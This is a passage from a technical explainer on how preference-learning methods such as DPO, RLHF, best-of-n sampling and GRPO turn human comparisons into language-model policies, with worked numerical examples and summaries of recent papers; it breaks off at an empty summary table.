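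Imitation also treats all mistakes alike. The training loss for a demonstrated answer y is −log π(y|x), which depends only on how probable the model makes that answer. If a model gives the nurse's answer 90% of the time, its loss is 0.105 whether it gives a harmless rewording or recommends a fatal dose the other 10% of the time.

The model's behavior in situations that nobody demonstrated depends on how the network happens to generalize. Agents can reach such situations through their own errors. If an agent departs from the demonstrator's behavior at 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without departing. A careful demonstrator may never have shown how to recover. Some tasks, like the simulated robot's backflip, are also easier to judge than to demonstrate.

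Comparisons can supply some of this missing information, but not if the model only imitates the winners. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained several language models on the chosen responses alone. The models got little better at giving chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones. This is unsurprising, since the training contains no information about relative quality. If a model imitated the winners of our 100 people's votes on all three pairs, it would give A 34% of the time, B 50% and C 16%. C's share comes entirely from votes against A, and the model never learns that C loses every vote against B.

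### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimization trains the policy on both the chosen and the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from RLHF. Their starting point is the formula for RLHF's ideal policy π*, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one, is impractical to compute for a language model, because it has a term for every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

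P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π that we are training, and to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If someone chose y_w over y_l, the loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is

m = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The policy's implicit reward for a response is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

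In the earlier cat example, the reference policy answers Luna 90% of the time and Miso 10%, people pick Miso over Luna 73% of the time, and β is 1. DPO, like RLHF, produces a policy that answers Miso 23% of the time. Miso's implicit reward is log(0.23/0.10), or about 0.84, and Luna's is log(0.77/0.90), or about −0.16. The difference is 1, which matches the 73% win rate.

Each training step tries to raise the log probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight of β × σ(−m). The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and shrinks toward zero as the margin m grows. The probabilities don't always move as intended, because both changes act on the same network. Chen and colleagues note that DPO can make both responses less probable. DPO needs only stored comparisons, whereas in RLHF the model must keep generating new responses for the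 reward model to score.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF give the same policy if they use the same comparisons and meet three conditions. The policy and the reward model must be unrestricted, so that training can set the value for each response independently. The comparisons must cover the possible responses well enough to determine all differences in reward. And training must find the exact optimum of each objective.

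With the same reference policy and β, DPO and RLHF give our 100 people the same mix of A, B and C. This holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, because both methods fit the same wrong model to the same data and make the same error. DPO therefore applies the same implicit voting rule as RLHF, even without training a separate reward model.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the size of this shared error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the votes for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the cyclic population, where the winning shares are 65%, 75% and 60%, they add up to 2.12. Preferences can fail this test without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C with 60% each, the model requires A to beat C with 69%, so a result of 60% doesn't fit.

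Wills and colleagues' measure is the average square of this sum over random triples of responses. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a term for the network's limited capacity plus a term for this measure. A larger network can shrink only the first term.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose the reference policy gives Miso and Luna 45% of the time each and Rex 10%, and the data contain only comparisons of Miso with Luna, which Miso wins 73% of the time. With β at 1, these two policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

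| Policy | Miso | Luna | Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 24.2% | 10% |
| Second | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

The loss depends only on the ratio of Miso's probability to Luna's, so a sensible policy and one that almost always says Rex can have the same loss. The second policy lowers Miso's probability from 45% to 1.5%, even though people prefer Miso. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses, and that penalty would be about 0.1 for the first policy and 2.2 for the second. RLHF would choose the second only if the reward model mistakenly gave Rex a high score.

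Raheja and Pochhi report that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, reach the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy that training could produce. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses needs data that cover only the best policy's responses. One remedy keeps DPO's loss on the stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on new responses. Another alternates between collecting comparisons of the current model's responses and training on those comparisons.

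*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimize the loss without making chosen responses more likely, by lowering the probabilities of rejected ones. It proposes replacing the policy's probability for the rejected response in the loss with a mixture of the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, which limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely.

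### How unlimited data can reverse a preference

Real language models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so they can't set the probability of each response independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that this limitation alone can make DPO fail, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

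DPO can be described as a projection. Every policy that the model can represent has an implicit reward function, and DPO finds the one whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, as measured by average KL divergence with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when none of the implicit reward functions is exactly right. Some errors are then unavoidable, and the weighting allows larger ones on rare pairs.

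Their main example has a model with a single adjustable number, θ, and three possible responses: a brief answer, a detailed answer and a refusal. The responses have probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, respectively, so raising θ makes the brief answer more likely and the detailed answer less likely. The true rewards are 1 for the brief answer, 2 for the detailed one and 0 for the refusal. At the start θ is 0, so all three responses are equally likely.

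Now suppose that 50 of every 60 comparisons are between the brief answer and the refusal, and the other two pairs get five each. People usually prefer the brief answer to the refusal, so DPO raises θ, which makes the detailed answer less likely even though it is the best of the three.

| Training | Brief | Detailed | Refusal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
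| DPO, equally many comparisons of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, mostly brief against refusal | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

All rows with training use β = 1. With the uneven data, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training. More data wouldn't help, because DPO has already found the exact optimum of its loss. Poor coverage isn't the cause either, since the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. RLHF with an accurate reward function can't lower the average reward for any type of model, because it can always stay at the reference policy.

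A model with one parameter shows that reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are in models with billions of parameters. The cause is realistic, though, because few developers know how often each kind of comparison should appear in their data, and under DPO that frequency affects which behavior the model learns.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. Without constraints, they could account for all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes them when they change the direction in which RLHF would first move the policy.

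In the example, the policy can represent only rewards of the form (u, −u, 0). The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The extra numbers can account for the second part, which favors neither raising nor lowering θ at the start. The first part favors the detailed answer, regardless of which pair is most common in the data. With β at 1, the model gives the detailed answer 51% of the time, which is better than DPO but less than RLHF's 67%. It falls short because the proof that AuxDPO matches RLHF applies only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

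AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of three models, two tests and two choices of training data. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the difficult multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro before it was trained on general preference data, 27.1% after training with DPO and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO.

### Whether RLHF or DPO does better

An inaccurate reward model can cancel RLHF's advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO according to whether the reward model or the policy is too limited. It assumes unlimited comparisons, exact optimization and a true reward function that generates the choices, and it measures success as the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

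| | The policy can match the ideal policy | The policy can't match it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model can match the true reward | Both methods are optimal | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| The reward model can't match it | DPO is optimal, and RLHF can do worse | Either can do better |

When the reward model and the policy are both too limited, RLHF and DPO perform equally well if the reward model can express exactly the same functions as the policy's implicit reward. In that case, online DPO, which collects comparisons of the policy's current responses during training, can outperform both. But when only the policy is too limited, even online DPO can't always match RLHF.

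Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used one with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues still argue that the policy is more often too limited, because the ideal policy can be far more complicated than the reward that defines it. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so the right probability for that token depends on the value of everything that might follow.

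This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The error in the learned reward can shrink in proportion to √(k log d / n), where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given error therefore grows with k log d for reward learning and with d for DPO. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, these quantities are about 92 and 10,000. The gap exists even though the policy model can represent the ideal policy.

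Experiments testing the theory used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and took the true rewards from an existing reward model. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers limited the policy, and training only the reward model's last layers limited the reward model. As the theory predicted, RLHF did better with the limited policy and DPO did better with the limited reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models learned more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer. These results support the theory, but they come from much smaller models than people use today.

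### Why a trained model can still favor the worse response

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed from the reference policy, so a model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still give the worse response more often. In the cat example, people prefer Miso to Luna 73% of the time, but the ideal policy answers Luna 77% of the time. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

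In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that popular open models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models trained with RLHF or DPO scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. The researchers compared these scores with those of an ideal policy, for which

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] × [a/(1 − a)]^(1/β)

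where a is the share of people who prefer y_w. The real models fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points, measured against the median ideal score over a range of β values. These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated. When every rater of a pair agreed, the researchers set a just below 100%, which makes the ideal policy favor the chosen response very strongly even if only a few people rated the pair.

The loss function helps explain why the order rarely changes. Suppose the worse response's log probability is 50 higher than the better one's under the reference policy, and β is 0.1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. To make the two responses equally probable, training has to close the gap of 50, which raises the margin to 0.1 × 50 = 5 and lowers the loss to −log σ(5), or about 0.007. When the loss has fallen only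 to 0.1, training has closed less than half of the gap, and the worse response is still hundreds of billions of times as probable as the better one.

A gap of 50 is not unusual for text, because a token with a probability of 37% lowers a response's log probability by 1, so 50 extra tokens like that create the gap. The weight on each pair also shrinks as its margin grows, so training slows down long before the order changes. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order before the model began to overfit.

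The optimal policy under the DPO objective can keep the reference policy's ordering of two responses even when most people prefer the opposite order. If the reference policy gives the worse response a log-probability 50 higher than the better one's, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy favors the better response only if more than 99.3% of people prefer it. A developer who wants the majority's favorite to be the most likely response needs a smaller β, a better reference policy or a different objective.

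In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every pair, the reference policy's log-probability gap in favor of the worse response is smaller than the difference in reward divided by β. The cat example violates this condition, with a gap of 2.2 and a difference in reward of 1, but both methods still give Miso 23% of the time. The condition correctly identifies when the methods' shared ideal policy favors the better response, but it doesn't determine whether the methods agree. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint to RLHF's objective that favors policies in which the preferred response is the more probable one.

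A low DPO loss does guarantee a minimum rate at which training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, though this is weaker than guaranteeing a correct order. In Wills and colleagues' analysis, this rate is within about 14 percentage points of the best possible if the loss is within 0.01 of the lowest that any predictor could achieve. They caution that both responses can become less probable while their ratio improves, so a high rate doesn't prove that the model writes better responses.

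Later measurements on different models and tests show a similar weakness. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained four versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO. The models' ranking accuracy was 65% to 82% on new examples from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, but only 53% to 56% on RM-Bench, which separates content from style. On RM-Bench, they ranked 90% to 92% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, and 13% to 19% when it had the worse style.

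Deng and colleagues argue that DPO keeps widening the margin on pairs that are already in the right order while correcting some misordered pairs too weakly. Their method drops the reference policy from the loss and sets a target margin for each pair. The target is zero for pairs whose margin is above the average for the current training batch, and grows the further a pair falls below that average. This raised accuracy on the hard cases to between 16% and 25%, still far below chance.

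Ranking accuracy, which is measured on stored responses, is also an imperfect guide to how well a model writes. Chen and colleagues found that it rose together with the model's win rate early in training, but later kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Separate reward models and implicit ones

A policy's implicit reward for a response compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference policy. This reward can therefore rank two responses correctly even when the policy gives the worse one a higher probability. Every model trained with DPO can serve as a reward model in this way, but researchers have found that these implicit reward models are usually less accurate on new responses than explicit ones, which are separate networks trained to output a score.

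Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two types by training both from the same six language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. Only the way of computing the reward differed. The table shows the share of pairs that each type ranked correctly after training on general conversations or on math.

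| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | New examples from the same dataset | 75% | 65% |
| Conversations | Reworded or translated responses | 67% | 60% |
| Conversations | Math and code | 62% | 72% |
| Math | New examples from the same dataset | 97% | 97% |
| Math | Math responses from another dataset | 99% | 52% |
| Math | Conversations and code | 51% | 52% |

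Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when only the wording changed, but equally well or worse when the subject changed.

Razin and colleagues attribute the explicit models' advantage to the way each type uses tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one raises the scores of others like it. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of individual tokens. If training makes "yes" more probable as the next word, "sure" may become less probable, although it means the same thing. Training that raises the reward of one response can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

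Researchers tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

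Razin and colleagues argue against another possible explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They use a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is much easier than finding one. Implicit reward models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but they couldn't produce a single valid route. To recognize a good response, the model only has to raise its probability by a fixed factor, so a response that was very unlikely before training can remain very unlikely.

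More recent results also favor explicit reward models, though less conclusively. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4 on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. Four explicit reward models of about the same size scored between 62 and 70. Their training data also differed from the DPO model's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using an explicit reward.

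## Where training methods change the target without saying so

Someone who uses a DPO-trained model to score responses knows they are turning a policy into a reward function. Other conversions are side effects of training. Fitting a reward model to a group's votes turns them into Borda scores, a KL penalty turns a reward into a distribution, and DPO turns comparisons directly into a policy. Some conversions are harder to notice because the code runs as before and only the meaning of the numbers changes.

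### Advantage mistaken for reward

Nearly all training methods assume that people comparing two clips of a robot or a game favor the one with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. This assumption ignores where each clip starts and ends. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalized, but most people would probably prefer the second.

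Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. An action's regret is how much less it is worth than the best available action, which is its advantage with the sign reversed. A clip's regret is the total over its actions, and

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

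Suppose a player loses one point for each step taken until reaching a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. The two models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has some regret because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a dollar or two for most moves. They then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These differences are modest, partly because the loss is always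 at least 0.69 on a pair that someone calls equal. Reward functions learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though with more data both models always did.

The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This probably favored the regret model, which assumes that people can recognize good decisions. But they also deliberately made the best route hard to work out.

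Suppose people judge by regret, but the developer's software is written for partial return. Both models give each step a number and add up the numbers in each clip, so the same code fits either one. In this case, the fitted numbers are advantages, but the developer will use them as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies the effects of this mistake.

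If the learned advantages are exact, the best policies stay the same. The courier with a discount of 0.9 shows why. The best achievable value is 9 from the depot and 10 from the station, which gives these advantages:

| Step | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to station | 0 | 0 |
| Station to customer | 10 | 0 |
| Depot straight to customer | 8 | −1 |

The advantage is the reward after potential shaping, with each state's potential equal to its best achievable value. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the courier can act perfectly by looking one step ahead. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards.

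But the advantages no longer show how much a delivery is worth. Like the courier's shaped reward, they would also still favor the station if the discount fell to 0.5, even though the direct route would then be better. Knox and colleagues count this insensitivity as a benefit because developers often choose the discount arbitrarily, but it is one only if the people who gave the preferences had the right discount in mind.

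Errors in the learned advantages can do more damage. People compare clips of equal length, so adding the same constant to every step fits their choices equally well. In the game where each step costs a point, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and a step back has an advantage of 0. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step, stepping away and back earns 1 point, and the agent does better by repeating this loop forever than by reaching the goal. If every loop loses points, the agent will try to finish, even in a task where it should keep going.

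In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, using the learned advantages as rewards led to different performance than taking the action with the highest advantage. Whether the best loop gained or lost points correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73 of those runs. One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change which action has the highest one.

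For chatbots, the conversion is harmless as long as developers score each response separately, since training then favors high scores whether the score is a reward or an advantage. It would matter if they added up scores over a conversation. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so if most scores happened to be positive, the model could get a higher total by prolonging the conversation.

### Teaching people to fit the model

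Developers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways to do this with similar games.

| Intervention | Choices moved toward partial return? | Choices moved toward regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's partial return or regret | Yes | Yes |
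| Teaching people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Rewording the question is much easier. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version for regret asked which reflected better decision-making.

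The effects of wording were hard to predict. In a game that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both what had happened in the clip and where it ended. The clearest effect was to move choices toward regret, which ignores luck. Choices that fit the assumed model more closely also didn't always lead to a better reward function. After people learned to calculate partial return, the reward functions learned from their choices were worse than those from an untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what partial-return preferences can determine.

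Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the first experiment. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who asks people which clip they prefer partly lets them decide what to judge. Asking about both outcomes and decisions might be better, since the answers contain different information. With a lottery, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgments of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

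### An order treated as magnitudes

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and we raise the highest reward to 4. The order stays the same, so a person who always picks the better response would make the same choices, but the ideal policy under a KL penalty changes a lot. The table uses β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time.

| Method | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
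|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| KL penalty, rewards 0, 1, 4 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |
| Best of two, either set of rewards | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The last row uses best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses independently, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With two samples, the user sees the lowest-scoring response only if both samples are that response, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The user sees the highest-scoring response unless neither sample is that response, which gives 1 − 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. The middle response gets the remaining 3/9. The calculation uses the order of the rewards but not their sizes.

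A developer who has only a ranking of responses can use best-of-n sampling without inventing magnitudes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for this method. With a KL penalty, the same ranking can produce very different policies, depending on the gaps between the rewards the model assigns. The gaps stop mattering only in extreme cases, such as when the penalty's weight, β, is so small that the best response gets nearly all the probability.

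For our original 100 people, the fitted rewards put B first, A second and C third. Best-of-two sampling from a uniform reference policy gives B 56% of the time, A 33% and C 11%. These shares would be the same if the fitted gaps were 100 times as large. With ten samples, B's share rises to 98%. The developer still chooses how strongly to favor the top response, but through the number of samples, n, instead of β.

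Best-of-n sampling ignores the size of reward differences, so it can strongly favor one of two nearly tied responses. Suppose a reward model scores the name Miso 2, Luna 1.99 and Rex −3, and the reference policy gives each name equally often. The best of ten samples is Miso 98% of the time, although its lead over Luna is trivial and might be an error in the reward model. With a KL penalty and β = 1, Miso and Luna each appear about half the time. A KL penalty is therefore better at preserving near-ties, but best-of-n sampling is safer when the order of the scores is reliable and the gaps between them aren't.

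### Normalization within a group

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts their rewards to

normalized reward = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If all the rewards are equal, the normalized rewards are zero. Training makes responses with positive normalized rewards more likely and those with negative ones less likely, while penalizing movement away from the reference policy.

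If the three responses in a group have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the normalized rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With rewards of 0, 1 and 4, they are −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37. Raising the highest reward makes training discourage the middle response, which it would otherwise have left alone.

Normalizing rewards within each group of answers usefully removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but it also removes their scale. If one of two answers to a medical question contains a fatal error, the pair gets the same normalized rewards, +1 and −1, as two cat names that differ only in taste. Groups of two preserve only the order of the rewards, and larger groups preserve only their relative spacing.

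Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies that the algorithm leads to. They look for stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged. For every response that such a policy can give,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − [a(y) − ā]/β)

Here a(y) is the average normalized reward y gets in groups with other responses from π, and ā is the average of a over π's responses. RLHF's ideal policy instead multiplies the reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the result.

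The difference comes from the normalized rewards and the penalty. GRPO's designers meant the penalty to estimate the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref), but Vojnovic and Yun show that at a stationary policy it affects training the same way as the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

Suppose again that the reference policy answers Luna 90% of the time and Miso 10%, and that the reward model always scores Miso higher. With β at 1, Miso's share in the final policy is:

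| Miso's lead in reward | RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 32% | 59% |
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 32% | 59% |

When there are two possible responses, GRPO gives the same result whether the better one is slightly or vastly better. With three possible responses, the size of the reward gaps also has no effect if GRPO uses groups of two. For example, with β at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the lowest, middle and highest-reward responses get probabilities of 18%, 24% and 58%, whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4.

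This matters more when β is small. The default in a popular training library was 0.04 when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. At that value, GRPO gives the better of two responses at least 96% of the probability with groups of two and 99.8% with very large groups, even if it leads by only 0.001 points. With the same β and lead, RLHF would leave Miso at about 10%.

In large groups, the penalty also weakens as training proceeds. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation, which shrinks as the model settles on one response. So as the model's responses become less varied, the penalty does less to prevent further narrowing.

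Two changes together restore the usual RLHF target: reweighting the penalty to match KL(π ‖ π_ref), and subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The first change alone gives an exponential formula, but with normalized rewards in place of the original ones. For groups of two, this is closely related to Nash learning. The analysis ignores clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, and a real training run may stop long before it reaches a stationary policy.

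The loss of scale matters less for problems with a single correct answer. If a program marks each solution right or wrong, there are only two possible rewards, and the gap between them is always the same, so its size carries no information. Losing the scale matters more for a reward model trained on human preferences, if its scores contain information about which mistakes are most serious.

### Testing the order and training on the magnitudes

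Developers usually test reward models by accuracy, the share of comparisons where the better response gets the higher score. Doubling the gap between two responses' scores leaves accuracy the same but can change the policy that RLHF produces.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of a popular accuracy test for reward models. Most of its questions ask a reward model to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Scores on the test correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, as expected, since both depend only on how the reward model orders responses. Scores also helped predict the results of PPO, but choosing the highest-scoring reward model wasn't enough, because training could go much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models.

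One part of the test does measure the size of score differences. If the prompt is to name a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally correct. A reward model gets credit if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that meets only the first condition could still teach a chatbot to say "red" every time.

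Razin and colleagues explain why a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict the result of reinforcement learning. They prove that training is slow when the responses a policy is likely to write all receive similar rewards, even if the reward model orders every pair of responses perfectly. The time needed to achieve a given improvement grows at least in proportion to 1/v^(1/3), where v is the variance of those rewards, averaged over prompts.

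The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model to supply the "true" rewards and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They also made a version of the true reward with the same order but smaller gaps. The table shows some of these on a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
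|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from stored responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps between rewards improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

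The negative correlation arises partly because the researchers included a reward they had designed to be accurate but slow, and they caution that accuracy is not always a bad sign. Accuracy matters more in longer training runs, where a policy has more time to exploit a reward model's mistakes. When they trained on a learned reward model for long enough, the true reward stopped rising and could fall.

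Some reward errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt with one excellent response, a mediocre one and many bad ones, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Suppose the policy gives the excellent response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and bad ones the rest, so the average reward is −0.44. As in Sinha and colleagues' analysis of mode collapse, the upward push on a response is its probability times its reward minus the average. That push is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one.

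The probability of the mediocre response therefore rises much faster, and the policy can end up producing it almost every time. Progress toward the excellent response then becomes very slow. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy would move straight toward the excellent one. An accuracy test might count that score as a mistake, for example if it compared the mediocre response with a bad one that the reward model scored slightly higher.

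Partial credit can also change what a model learns. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. Giving half a point for each constraint sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, either reward scheme tended to work well.

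Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a better accuracy measure. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's current average, since training is unlikely to make them more common. The researchers then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

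Other studies find that a reward model's accuracy is a weak predictor of policy quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 experiments in which reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and reports that its own test of personal preferences predicts the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

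*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies, while a measure that also checked the reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. On one of the benchmarks, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, checking the reasons revealed differences between models that verdict accuracy did not. A reward model that picks the right answer because that answer is longer will pass many tests, but it will also teach the policy to write longer answers.

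A reward model's accuracy can also change during training. In a simple simulation, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) began with a reward model that was accurate on the initial policy's outputs. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Three rounds of retraining the reward model, with more weight on outputs typical of the current policy, brought the policy close to optimal. An accuracy score is therefore most informative when the test responses resemble those the policy will produce during training and the developer will use only the reward model's ranking of responses.

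### What each conversion discards

A developer can convert each of the four targets into any of the others. The table lists one common way to make each conversion, what it discards, and any information the developer has to add.

| From | To | Method | What it discards or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
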